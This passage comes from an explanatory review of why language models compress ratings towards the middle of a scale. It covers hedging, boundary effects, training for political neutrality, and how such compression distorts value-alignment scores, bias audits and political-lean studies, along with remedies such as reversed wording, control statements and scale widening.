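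Ansari's results partly support the imitation explanation. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people asked for a random digit try to sound spontaneous, and so avoid the ends, the midpoint and even numbers. Chat models also avoid the ends, but they don't generally avoid the midpoint, and they consistently prefer odd numbers only when the range is 1 to 100. They also avoid multiples of ten, which Kubovy and Psotka's theory doesn't predict. Ansari could not check whether any of these patterns came from the alignment data, because the developers have not published it.

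### Hedging under uncertainty

A rater who is unsure may choose a middling score because it limits the possible error. This can be the best strategy for each item but still make the overall range of scores too narrow.

Suppose the true scores of a group of items have a mean of μ (mu) and a variance of S, the signal variance. The rater does not see the true score θ directly, but only an impression, x, which equals θ plus a random error. These errors average zero, are unrelated to the true scores and have a variance of N, the noise variance. The rater starts from the mean and moves some fraction w of the way towards the impression:

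guess = μ + w(x − μ)

If w is 1, the rater takes every impression at face value. If w is 0, every item receives the mean. The average squared error of the guesses is

(1 − w)²S + w²N

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between items, and the second is the cost of trusting the noise. Raising w reduces the first cost and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)S + 2wN, equals zero, which gives

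w = S/(S + N)

With a signal variance of 3 and a noise variance of 2, w is 3/5 = 0.6. The best guess for an item that seems 5 points above the mean is therefore only 3 points above it. This weighting gives an average squared error of 1.2, compared with 2 for a rater who trusts every impression and 3 for one who always gives the mean.

Although each guess is the best available for its item, the guesses are closer together than the true scores. Impressions have a variance of S + N = 5, so the guesses have a variance of 0.6² × 5 = 1.8, while the true scores have a variance of 3. For items with a true score of θ, the average guess is μ + w(θ − μ). If μ is also the midpoint of the scale, this is proportional compression with k = w.

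If raters are hedging, their ratings should therefore move towards the average they expect, which may not be the midpoint, and should move further when their information is worse. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on judgments of length, position, distance and duration with known answers. In an experiment on the ratio of two lines, Llama 4 Maverick's estimates moved towards the centre of the range it had seen, much as Hollingworth's students misjudged the largest and smallest squares.

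Ma and colleagues described this pull with the same weighted average as above. They then made five changes that should have strengthened it, such as blurring the images or letting the model see more of its earlier trials. In 23 of 27 combinations of model and task, more changes had the predicted effect than the opposite one, but all five had the predicted effect in only four combinations. Most of the changes had the opposite effect on Qwen 2.5 VL in the line task. One change told the models to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so not all of the hedging was spontaneous.

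Hedging accounts well for GPT-5-mini's estimates of typing results, which moved towards the workers' average by nearly the ideal amount. It explains the simulated shoppers' answers less well. A person's age and income are weak predictors of whether they will buy a product, so the best guess for nearly everyone would be the average answer. That average was 4, not 3, so hedging could explain the shoppers' answers only if the models also misjudged how much people like new products.

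When a model rates its own opinion, the source of its uncertainty is less clear, but it may be unsure what the statement means. "Cities should ban private cars from their centres" doesn't specify how large the centre is or whether disabled drivers are exempt. A model that would strongly support some versions of the ban and mildly oppose others might answer +1 as a compromise. Tabach gives three possible explanations for why "slightly" and three similar words all produced a share of 0.50: the model may be hedging, 50% may be common in training text, or alignment may reward moderate answers.

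### Errors at the boundary

Random errors produce some inward bias near the ends of a scale, even if the rater has no preference for the middle. Suppose a rater's impression is correct half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low a quarter of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, items with a true score of 3 average 3 because the errors cancel out. When the true score is 5, the rater can't give a 6, so impressions that are too high also become 5s. These items receive a 5 three-quarters of the time and a 4 otherwise, for an average of 4.75.

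An item with a true rating of 4 still averages 4 in this example, so the bias appears only at the ends. More accurate impressions would remove the bias, although it looks like mild endpoint avoidance. Larger errors would also bias ratings further from the ends.

Averaging repeated answers creates a similar problem. If a model has a 90% chance of answering 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, ten independent answers will all be 9 only about 35% of the time. Otherwise, their average falls below 9. A chart of such averages, like the ones Sato and colleagues used, will therefore show fewer end values than the individual answers do.

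The boundary can't fully explain GPT-5's ratings of the clock drawings. If a rater's impressions are too high as often as they are too low, at least half of the perfect drawings should still receive a 5, and the true 4s should receive it less often. GPT-5 gave a 5 to less than a quarter of the perfect drawings and to a slightly larger share of the true 4s. It must also have applied too high a standard for a 5, been biased toward giving 4s, or consistently underestimated the best drawings.

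### Training for political neutrality

On political questions, the developer may want a middling answer. A company might train its chat model to describe both sides of a dispute without taking a position. A rating of 0 for the car ban would then be correct behaviour. Calling that rating a compressed version of a stronger opinion assumes that the model has such an opinion.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found that neutral answers become more common after instruction tuning. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported each post, opposed it, were neutral or were unsure. In a comparison of three base models with their chat versions, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B.

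Osman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models politically neutral may be responsible. But the chat models may also have been better at using all of the options, as the Llama base model never answered "neutral". Some posts were unclear out of context, so "neutral" was a reasonable answer to them. The neutral option was a separate category, not the midpoint of a graded scale, so the results don't show whether models would soften strong agreement to mild agreement on such a scale.

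Few neutral answers stayed neutral when the researchers asked about the same post in different ways. They used five multiple-choice questions and two requests for a written reply or comment. The stances that did stay the same were mostly support or opposition. In a close reading of 30 cases where the methods disagreed, all five refusals to take a political position came in answers to multiple-choice questions. A general policy of neutrality should have affected the written replies too.

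Models seem fairly neutral in ordinary conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions that users had asked ChatGPT, then had other models judge both ChatGPT's original replies and the new ones. The judges classed 81% of the original replies as neutral, and 64% to 80% of the newer models' replies, depending on the model. But many users only wanted information, and a factual reply can be neutral without any special training.

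Training for neutrality should affect disputed political questions much more than clock drawings or translations, and its effect should appear in the chat model but not in its base model. Kour and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction, because the models they tested were close to neutral on religion but took firm sides on women's rights and the environment. A developer's written policy could show which topics the developer meant to cover, but not whether the training worked or whether a model that avoids taking sides in conversation also chooses the midpoint of a scale.

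### How the causes combine and how to separate them

These causes can reinforce each other. Suppose a base model is uncertain about each item and spreads its probability over several scores to reflect that uncertainty. In the earlier example, the best guesses have a variance of 1.8, and the remaining uncertainty about each item has a variance of 1.2. If the software draws scores at random from the model's probabilities, these variances add up to 3, the same as the variance of the true scores. The drawn scores have the right spread overall, but individually they are less accurate than the best guesses.

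If alignment then concentrates the probability on the most likely score, most of the variation from random draws disappears, and the variance falls towards 1.8. Setting the temperature to zero has the same effect. So hedging and alignment together can produce central tendency even if alignment doesn't favour the middle. This could also explain why a higher temperature did so little for the simulated shoppers. When nearly all the probability is on one score, random draws rarely produce anything else.

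Through imitation, a model could learn the average it hedges towards. If it has learned that most ratings are near a particular value, such as 3 or 8, it will move its uncertain guesses towards that value. The boundary of the scale would then remove some of the remaining end values.

To separate the causes, researchers would need a model like OLMo 2, which has a version available from every stage of training. They could have each version score the same items, whose true scores are known and spread evenly over the scale, and record the probability of every possible score as well as the final answer. They could then change one condition at a time.

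| Cause | Change to make | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Compare successive training stages | Probability concentrates on fewer scores at each stage |
| Imitation | Train copies on ratings from people who use or avoid the ends | Each copy adopts its raters' habit on new items |
| Hedging | Give less information, and show examples whose average is not the midpoint | Scores move further towards the examples' average |
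| Boundary | Add values beyond both ends, without changing what the existing values mean | Inward errors at the old ends disappear |
| Political neutrality | Compare disputed political statements with other statements | Midpoint answers increase after alignment, mainly on the political statements |

Researchers have already done parts of this. Jang and colleagues compared training stages, and Ma and colleagues varied the quality of the information, but neither used ratings on a fixed scale of quality or agreement. The political comparison is the hardest to interpret because the statements have no true scores. It can show that alignment changed a model's answers, but not whether the earlier or later answers were closer to the model's real position.

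## Does a middling score mean a moderate opinion?

A middling score can come from a moderate opinion, or from a strong one that the model rated closer to the middle because of central tendency bias, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers still use such scores to decide which people a model resembles and whether chatbots pull their users' politics towards the centre. Several checks can rule out particular errors, but none measures a model's real opinion.

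### How compression changes a result

Suppose a model's true stances on two policies are +1.8 and +0.6 on a scale from −2 to +2, and its ratings have a compression factor of 0.6. The recorded scores are 1.08 and 0.36, and the gap between them falls from 1.2 to 0.72. If the model can answer only in whole numbers, the scores round to +1 ("agree") and 0 ("neither agree nor disagree"). Without compression, they would have rounded to +2 and +1.

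The table gives the rounded answer for every positive stance. Negative stances mirror it.

| True stance | Answer without compression | Answer with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.83 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.83 to 1.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | +2 | +1 |

The model never answers +2, because even a true +2 becomes 1.2, which rounds to 1. The same is true for any k below 0.75, because a score must be at least 1.5 to round to 2. Proportional compression can therefore look like endpoint avoidance when answers are whole numbers.

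Compression alone doesn't change the signs, order or correlations of the ratings. Rounding then creates ties and zeros, but it never reverses a sign or an order. If the model's answers vary, averaging repeated answers can recover some of the lost detail. For example, a model that answers +1 in 92% of its replies and +2 in the other 8% averages 1.08.

This compression most affects comparisons of distance. A model with a true stance of +2 scores 1.2, which is 0.8 from the people who share its view and only 0.2 from people at +1. A researcher looking for the closest group would pick the wrong one. Dividing the score by k (0.6 here) would correct this, but only if the researcher knew k.

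### Matching models to people

Studies of models' values often rely on such distances. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 30 countries who had answered the European Social Survey. They asked each model 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change and gender equality, repeated each question 20 times, and kept the model's most common answer to each. Their alignment score is 1 minus the normalised distance between a model's answer and a person's, averaged over the questions, so identical answers score 1.

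A score like this rewards answers in the middle, even from a model with no opinion. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly across a scale from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 3 is 1.2 points away from them on average. Dividing by 4, the largest possible distance, gives 0.3, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.70. A model that always answers 4 scores 0.65, and one that always answers 5 scores 0.50.

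The real models scored between 0.58 and 0.75 on the questions that all ten answered. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by Mistral Large, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other six scored 0.61 or less. Wightman and colleagues report that Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model tend to choose middle answers, but they identify the Opus model as version 4.7 in their main text and 4.6 in their appendix. These models' high scores may partly reflect a safe position in the middle of the scale rather than values they share with Europeans.

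Wightman and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which groups of people the models agree with most. Middling answers could distort this comparison too, because some groups may answer more strongly than others. To test for this distortion, they scored a synthetic model that always chooses the midpoint. This model has no opinions, so it can agree more with one group than another only because the groups differ in how strongly they answer.

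On a five-point question, the synthetic model, which always chooses the midpoint, scores 0.75 with a person who answers 2 or 4 and 0.50 with a person who answers 1 or 5. If one group gives end answers instead of mild ones 10 percentage points more often than another group, the model's average score with that group is 0.025 lower. Averaged over the ten real models, the gap between men and women was 0.0095, and the gap between the people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.0385. A modest difference in answering style could produce gaps of that size if a model always chose the midpoint.

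The groups did differ in how strongly they answered. But the real models agreed more with richer, better educated and less religious people, and the synthetic model's results did not match this main pattern. Wightman and colleagues conclude that answering style can't explain their central findings, though it may contribute to the results for some groups. The test can help check whether answering style explains differences between groups, but it cannot show whether Mistral Large's middling answers reflect moderate values.

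### False findings of bias in LLM judges

Compression can also make a consistent judge look unfair. Suppose human experts rate two groups of texts from 1 to 5 and give group A an average of 4.8 and group B an average of 3.2. An LLM judge sees the same quality as the experts but has a compression factor of 0.6. Its averages are

A: 3 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 4.08

B: 3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 3.12

The judge's scores are 0.72 points below the experts' for group A and 0.08 points below for group B. An auditor who compared these errors would find a bias of 0.64 points against group A, although the judge applied the same rule to every text. An auditor could make the same mistake with any group whose work is far from the midpoint.

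The auditor could instead compare texts that the experts scored equally. The judge in the example gives such texts the same score whichever group they come from, so the apparent bias disappears. This comparison requires accurate expert scores. If they contain random errors, group A texts that the experts scored 4 will on average be better than group B texts with the same expert score, and the judge will seem to favour group A.

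*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tests models for demographic bias in hiring, lending and medical triage, gives an example of a related mistake. Rewording the instructions seemed to change the gap between racial groups in job application ratings. The effect shrank to 0.02 points or less when the analysis compared ratings of the same applications, because it had come from differences in which applications each group contained. A further test that gave every application the same mix of groups confirmed this.

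Compression can hide a real bias as well as create a false one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* sets 0.090 rating points as the margin for treating a difference as negligible. If compression shrinks differences to 0.6 of their true size (k = 0.6), a true difference of 0.15 points would shrink to 0.09, exactly that margin. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores helps, because proportional compression shrinks both by the same factor.

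### The Financial Times analysis

The best-known claim that chatbots are moderate comes from John Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He found that all the chatbots tested moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left.

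The users in these conversations were also language models. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, several times with these users. Half of the users had no political background, and half had a persona based on a real American's beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched users with chatbots using YouGov polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer. It is unclear whether the analysis used a widened scale or rescaled the scores, so the effect of central tendency on its results is also unclear.

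James Rosen-Birch criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). According to him, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final position as a weighted average of the user's initial opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). Burn-Murdoch justified this by citing a study of political persuasion in the journal *Science*. Rosen-Birch objects that the study used no such formula and tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, whereas ordinary chatbots have no such instructions.

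If this description is correct, the formula almost guarantees that users with extreme views will become more moderate. Let u be the user's initial position and c the chatbot's, both from −2 to +2. The final position is

0.8u + 0.2c

A user at +2 ends up below +2 unless the chatbot is also at +2. If the chatbot is at −0.5, a user at +2 moves to +1.5 and a user at −2 moves to −1.7, so hardliners on both sides move inwards even though the chatbot leans to one side. If the chatbot takes the same position with everyone, the spread of users' opinions falls by 20%, whatever that position is.

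Compression would add to this effect. Suppose a chatbot fully agrees with a user at +2 but its position is scored as 1.2. The formula then moves the user to 1.84, so a conversation without disagreement counts as moderating. The direction each chatbot pulls people is more informative, because neither the weights nor compression would make Grok lean right and GPT lean left.

Rosen-Birch also objects that one language model's effect on another may not resemble its effect on a person, which applies to the whole design, and that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The second objection is not quite fair, since Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still moved inwards when the chatbots knew their politics. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, dispute the broader conclusion that chatbots will reduce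 polarisation. Whether they do depends on how people use them as well as on the positions they take.

A study that did not use ratings found some evidence of moderation. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The 77 writing tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared the results with the positions of the parties in parliament. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT wrote mostly neutral texts. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

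The models gave no ratings, so central tendency on a rating scale can't explain these results. But the three categories don't distinguish a mild argument from a passionate one, and a model could also end up in the middle by arguing for the left's position on some issues and the right's on others.

### Reversed wording

Acquiescence, a tendency to agree, can produce misleading scores. Researchers can detect it by asking about a statement and its opposite. A model that answers +1 to "Cities should ban private cars from their centres" should answer −1 to "Cities should allow private cars in their centres". If it answers +1 to both, the scores reflect a tendency to agree rather than a position on cars.

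Let θ be the model's true stance on the ban, k its compression factor and g its tendency to agree. Its answers are

original statement: kθ + g

reversed statement: −kθ + g

Half the difference between the two answers is kθ, which Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the net bias in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. Half the sum of the answers is g, and they call its absolute value the swing. A model that answers +1 and −1 has a net bias of +1 and a swing of 0, while one that answers +1 both times has a net bias of 0 and a swing of 1.

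Guey and colleagues applied this to seven disputes between the United States and China, in English and Mandarin. One item was the claim that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse swapped the two outcomes. The models chose one of four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. The researchers converted 19,712 responses to a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US).

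Mistral Small agreed more than any other model, averaging +1.22 across both wordings. Its net bias was only +0.05, so a survey with only one wording could have shown strong opinions that disappear when the wording is reversed. Qwen3.6 Plus had a net bias of −0.73, a clear lean towards China.

Both models had an overall swing of 0.22, and Guey and colleagues conclude that they are equally inclined to agree, but that figure is hard to interpret. On a single topic, the swing should equal the size of the model's average agreement with the two wordings, which for Mistral was 1.22 across the topics. But agreeing with the first wording counted as pro-US on some topics and pro-China on others, so most of Mistral's tendency to agree probably cancelled out when the researchers combined the topics. Calculating the size of the swing on each topic before averaging would avoid this.

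Mistral's net bias of +0.05 also doesn't establish that it is neutral, because that figure partly averages opposite leanings in English and Mandarin. Every model leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English, by at least 0.49 points, so Mistral's bias must have been about +0.29 or higher in English and −0.20 or lower in Mandarin.

Reversed wording also can't detect compression, because the net bias is kθ, not θ. A strong supporter of the car ban with k = 0.5 and a mild supporter with k = 1 both answer +1 and −1. The ends of the scale can add a further error. A model with a true stance of +2 and a tendency to agree of 1 would need to answer +3 to the original statement, but can only answer +2. It answers −1 to the reverse, so its net bias is 1.5 instead of 2. Guey and colleagues also note that a model inclined to agree with particular ideas in either wording would appear to have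 a real position.

### Paired statements in both orders

Researchers can also put two competing positions in one question and ask which the model supports, rather than asking whether it agrees with a single assertion. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses this format for issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Its five-point scale runs from support for one position to support for the other. The midpoint means indifference, and there is no option for supporting both.

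Since neither position naturally comes first, the question needs to appear in both orders. If a model answers 2 when nuclear power is on the left of the scale, it should answer 4 when nuclear power is on the right. If it answers 2 both times, it favours whichever position comes first. Reversing the second answer and averaging the two gives 3, so a preference for the first option would look like indifference.

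The models in Nikolaev's study seldom gave neutral answers, even though reasonable people disagree on these questions. Their answers were often incoherent, but where they did take a position, different models tended to take the same one. This is evidence against a general tendency to choose the midpoint on opinion questions. An average near 3 may come from a model that rarely chose 3, so it is worth inspecting the separate answers before averaging them.

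Even a consistent pair of answers doesn't show how strong an opinion is. With k = 0.5, a true 1 becomes 2 in the first order and a true 5 becomes 4 in the second, which are the same scores a model with a mild preference would give. The format also has no option for mixed positions. A model that favors keeping existing nuclear plants open but opposes building new ones has to pick a side or answer as if it were indifferent.

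### Refusals and neutral answers

A score of 0 can mean that a model sees equal merit on both sides or that it declined to answer. Combining the two can make strong opinions look mild. If a model refuses a share q of the questions and each refusal counts as 0, then

overall average = (1 − q) × average of the answers it gave

This has the same effect on the average as compression with k = 1 − q, even if the model uses the scale perfectly whenever it answers.

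The effect is large for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite. Guey and colleagues scored refusals, neutral replies and replies without a usable answer as 0, and these made up 57.7% of the model's responses. The remaining answers averaged −1.70, close to the pro-China end of the scale. Including the zeros brings the average to about −0.72, which suggests a moderate lean.

The zeros were also concentrated on particular topics. They made up 79.7% of the responses on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme but 27.3% of those on trade, so leaving them out gives more weight to trade. The figure of −1.70 describes only Seed's nonzero answers, and its position on the other questions could be stronger or weaker.

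Wightman and colleagues left refusals out, and their main comparison used only questions that every model had answered at least once. The share of refused or invalid answers ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. One of the excluded questions asked for a position on a left-right scale. The comparison therefore omits some of the political questions on which a model's caution would matter most. Reporting each topic's refusal rate alongside the average of the answers given keeps both visible.

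Even an explicit neutral answer may depend on the format. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used five models to judge items on questions with no agreed answer, either one at a time or in pairs. On one set of questions with conflicting answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave neutral verdicts 60% of the time for single items and less than 1% of the time for pairs. Neutral verdicts were more common for single items in most comparisons, although GPT-4o gave more of them for pairs on two sets of questions. A neutral verdict on a single item therefore doesn't show that the model would stay neutral if it had an alternative to consider.

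Separating refusals from balanced answers usually requires someone to read the replies. Guey and colleagues used an LLM judge for this and compared its judgements with a person's on 150 mostly difficult replies. The two agreed exactly on 82.7% and disagreed about the direction of the stance on 4.7%. Most disagreements were about strength or neutrality, the distinctions that matter here. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives another reason for human checks. LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's ratings of itself in a way that human ratings did not. An LLM judge could therefore appear to confirm that a model is moderate when human readers would disagree.

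### The answers behind a central position

Political tests often reduce dozens of answers to one or two scores. The Political Compass Test, which Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used to compare chatbots, uses responses to 62 statements to place the respondent on an economic and a social axis. Very different sets of answers can produce a position near the centre.

Suppose four economic statements have scores from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The table shows three invented models with the same average.

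| Model | Four scores | Average | Average distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild views on both sides | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong views on both sides | −2, +2, −2, +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average distance from 0 ignores the direction of each answer, so opposite views don't cancel out. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, so a model that follows its instructions can't produce the last row. A central position on that test always requires answers that offset one another.

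The five American models in the study by Guey and colleagues averaged +0.12 overall, close to neutral, because their scores on different topics partly cancelled out. They averaged −1.02 on the role of the dollar, where they favoured China's side, and +0.82 on Taiwan, where they favoured the American side. The average distance from 0 across the seven topics was 0.52, more than four times the overall score. Aldahoul and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in American politics.

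A model that chooses at random will give similar numbers of left-wing and right-wing answers, and so can a model with real but conflicting views. Inspecting individual answers can't distinguish the two. Researchers can repeat each question, since real views should stay the same from one attempt to the next. The repeats need different wordings or answer orders, because a stable preference for one answer position can also look like a set of views.

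This check also can't detect compression. If the second model in the table had a compression factor of 0.6, its answers would round to −1 and +1, the same as the first model's. Researchers could show that both models take sides, but not that one does so strongly.

### Control statements

The most direct way to test whether a model avoids the ends of the scale is to include statements that deserve a strong answer. If a model rates "Slavery is wrong" as +1, its +1 on the car ban is weak evidence of a mild opinion. A +2 on the slavery statement would show that the model uses the top of the scale for at least some statements.

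Guey and colleagues included some statements on which scientists agree, such as that human activity has contributed more to recent warming than natural variability. Some models had a net bias of +2 and no swing on these, meaning they strongly agreed with the correct statement and strongly disagreed with its reverse. Mistral again had the largest swing, at 0.44. The geopolitical questions had the same four answers, so the models with a net bias of +2 could use the ends of that scale.

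Researchers can use control items for LLM judges too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate correct and incorrect answers from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points out of a possible 4. When the judges also received the correct answer for reference, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap grew to 3.30. Much of the apparent compression in the first ratings came from uncertainty about which answers were right, not from reluctance to use the ends of the scale.

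A control statement can therefore fail because a model lacks the relevant information, and it can pass even when ratings are somewhat compressed. With k = 0.8, a true +2 becomes 1.6 and rounds back to +2, while a true +1.8 becomes 1.44 and rounds to +1. Several controls of different strengths would be more sensitive to compression, but researchers would first need to agree on what counts as a true +1.

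The larger difficulty is that a model may treat controls and disputed questions differently. Developers may train it to be even-handed on politics and direct about established facts. The table shows four invented models that all answer +1 to the car ban, and how each answers the reverse statement and a control whose correct answer is +2.

| Reason for the +1 | Reversed statement | Control |
|---|---|---|
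| Mild support | −1 | +2 |
| Strong support, with k = 0.6 on every topic | −1 | +1 |
| No opinion, but a tendency to agree | +1 | +2 |
| Strong support, with k = 0.6 on politics only | −1 | +2 |

The second and third models each fail one check. The first and last give identical answers throughout, so reversed wording and non-political controls cannot distinguish them, even when combined. A political control might, but if everyone expects a strong answer to a political statement, the developer probably did not train the model to treat that statement as disputed.

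## How does asking on a wider range and mapping back work?

Range widening means asking for a number on a scale with more points than the analysis needs. Mapping back means sorting those numbers into fewer categories. A researcher who wants five categories of opinion on the car ban, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", might ask for a number from −10 to +10 instead of −2 to +2. A model that never picks the endpoints of a scale could still show strong agreement by answering +8 or +9.

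### From prompt to category

The researcher first chooses a range whose midpoint the model can give as an answer. −10 to +10 and 0 to 100 both work, but 1 to 10 has no middle answer in whole numbers. Round end points are also safer. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM judge's normalised scores changed far more on a scale ending at 7.2 than on one ending at 7.

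The prompt then describes the ends and the middle in words:

> How far do you agree with this statement? "Cities should ban private cars from their centres." Answer with a whole number from −10 to +10, where −10 means you completely disagree, 0 means you neither agree nor disagree, and +10 means you completely agree. Reply with the number only, or with "no answer" if you do not want to take a position.

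The "no answer" option keeps refusals separate from neutral scores.

How often a rater should use the ends of a scale depends on how the scale describes them. *IssueBench* (2025) uses a five-point scale for the stance of texts written by models, and reserves the end values for texts that present only one side. A text that argues for one side throughout but closes by briefly mentioning an objection gets a 2 or a 4. A rater who seldom gives a 1 or a 5 on that scale may simply be following the instructions.

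A badly worded endpoint can also produce what looks like endpoint avoidance. The seven-point toxicity scale in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines a 6 as "explicit discrimination or severe verbal attack" and a 7 as something many people would probably find offensive, or hate speech. Being offensive is milder than being a severe verbal attack, so a careful rater could reasonably give a severe attack a 6.

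Researchers can also label the values in between. Jo and colleagues used nine labels for political leaning on their 21-point scale, from "far left" through "neutral" to "far right". This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it may cancel the effect of widening the scale. If the prompt defines 7 to 10 as "strongly agree", a model that tends to avoid that label may avoid the whole band, just as it avoided +2 on the short scale.

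Jo and colleagues also told the models to use the full scale, including its end points, when the evidence supported it. That instruction might reduce endpoint avoidance by itself. A researcher who adds it and widens the range at the same time can't tell which change caused any improvement.

The next step is to ask the question several times, with the direction of the scale reversed in half of the prompts. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on moral dilemmas, does this with a scale from 1 to 7 and averages the results. The original human questionnaire mentioned only 1, 4 and 7, but the benchmark's prompts list all seven numbers because models are sensitive to which options a prompt mentions. The sample prompt for the car ban has the same weakness as the questionnaire, since it mentions only −10, 0 and +10. Listing all 21 numbers would fix it.

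Researchers need a rule for unusable replies. Sato and colleagues discarded replies that weren't numbers and moved any number outside the range to the nearest end. On a scale from −10 to +10, a reply of 12 would become +10. This is sensible, but it creates end scores that the model never gave, so a study of endpoint avoidance should count them separately.

The researcher then normalises the scores and sorts them into categories. Five categories of equal width have cut points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to −6, −2, 2 and 6 on the wide scale. In the examples below, scores exactly on a cut point go to the milder category, so 2 counts as neutral and 6 as "agree".

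The final category can depend on whether the researcher averages the scores before or after sorting them into categories. Suppose a model answers +5 six times and +10 four times. The average, +7, falls in "strongly agree", but most of the answers fall in "agree". Reporting the separate answers alongside the final category lets readers see such cases.

### What widening can and cannot repair

Suppose a model's true stances on two statements are +4 and +8 on the scale from −10 to +10. On the scale from −2 to +2, these are 0.8 and 1.6, which an undistorted rater would round to +1 ("agree") and +2 ("strongly agree"). The table shows how the two forms of central tendency affect the ratings on each scale.

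| Distortion and scale | True stance of +4 | True stance of +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint avoidance, −2 to +2 | +1, agree | +1, agree |
| Endpoint avoidance, −10 to +10 | +4, agree | +8, strongly agree |
| Compression with k = 0.6, −2 to +2 | 0.48 rounds to 0, neutral | 0.96 rounds to +1, agree |
| Compression with k = 0.6, −10 to +10 | 2.4 rounds to +2, neutral | 4.8 rounds to +5, agree |

A model that avoids endpoints never answers +2 on the short scale, so both stances come out as "agree." On the wide scale it avoids only −10 and +10, so each stance maps back to its correct category.

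With proportional compression, the wide scale gives the same wrong categories as the short one. The model moves every score 40% of the way to the midpoint, however wide the scale is. Even a true +10 becomes +6, which is still only "agree". Widening the scale alone therefore corrects endpoint avoidance but not proportional compression.

The wide scale preserves more detail under compression. True stances of +5 and +8 would both become +1 on the short scale, but +3 and +5 on the wide one. Both scores still count as "agree", so the categories are no better, but the researcher can see which stance is stronger.

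*When Does Widening the Scale Help?* (2026), an anonymous manuscript, reports the same combination in simulated data. Its simulated judge distorts each item's true quality with a fixed formula and rounds the result to a scale with between 3 and 100 points. Widening the scale from 5 points to 50 improved the ranking of the items in 84% of the conditions but did not remove the distortion. The remaining distortion is built into the design, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of points.

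The manuscript also models central tendency poorly. Three of its four distortions mostly push scores away from the middle, although it describes all four as compression. The "mild" one, for example, turns a normalised score of 0.75 into 0.84. Only the fourth consistently pulls scores inwards, turning 0.75 into 0.625. In that condition, widening the scale raised the rank correlation for simulated summaries by 0.364, so ranking did improve in the one condition that simulates central tendency.

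Asking on a wider range and mapping back corrects endpoint avoidance only if two assumptions about the model hold. The first is that it avoids only the outermost number, rather than strong answers in general. A model that avoids +2 because it means "strongly agree" may also avoid everything above +6 on the wider scale. The second is that it uses the numbers in between. If it answers only in multiples of five, a form of heaping, the scale from −10 to +10 has just five usable values and is no better than the short one. If the model also avoids endpoints, it would report a true +8 as +5.

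A wider scale is useful because it offers more values, but a narrow scale that accepts decimals can offer them too. On a scale from −2 to +2, a model could answer 1.6, which has the same normalised score of 0.9 as +8 on the wide scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) allows fractions on every scale it compares, so the scales differ in range but not in how finely a rater can answer. Models may still answer mostly in whole numbers, in which case a wider scale would give them more values in practice.

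### Choosing the cut points

Equal-width cut points divide the long scale into categories of the same size. With nearest-point cut points, the researcher places the short scale's five answers at −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 on the long scale and assigns each score to the closest one by dividing the score by 5 and rounding. The cut points are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so the two end categories are half as wide as the others.

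With equal-width categories, a score of 7 counts as "strongly agree" because it is above 6. Dividing it by 5 instead gives 1.4, which rounds to +1, or "agree". Among whole-number scores, only 7 and −7 change category between the two rules.

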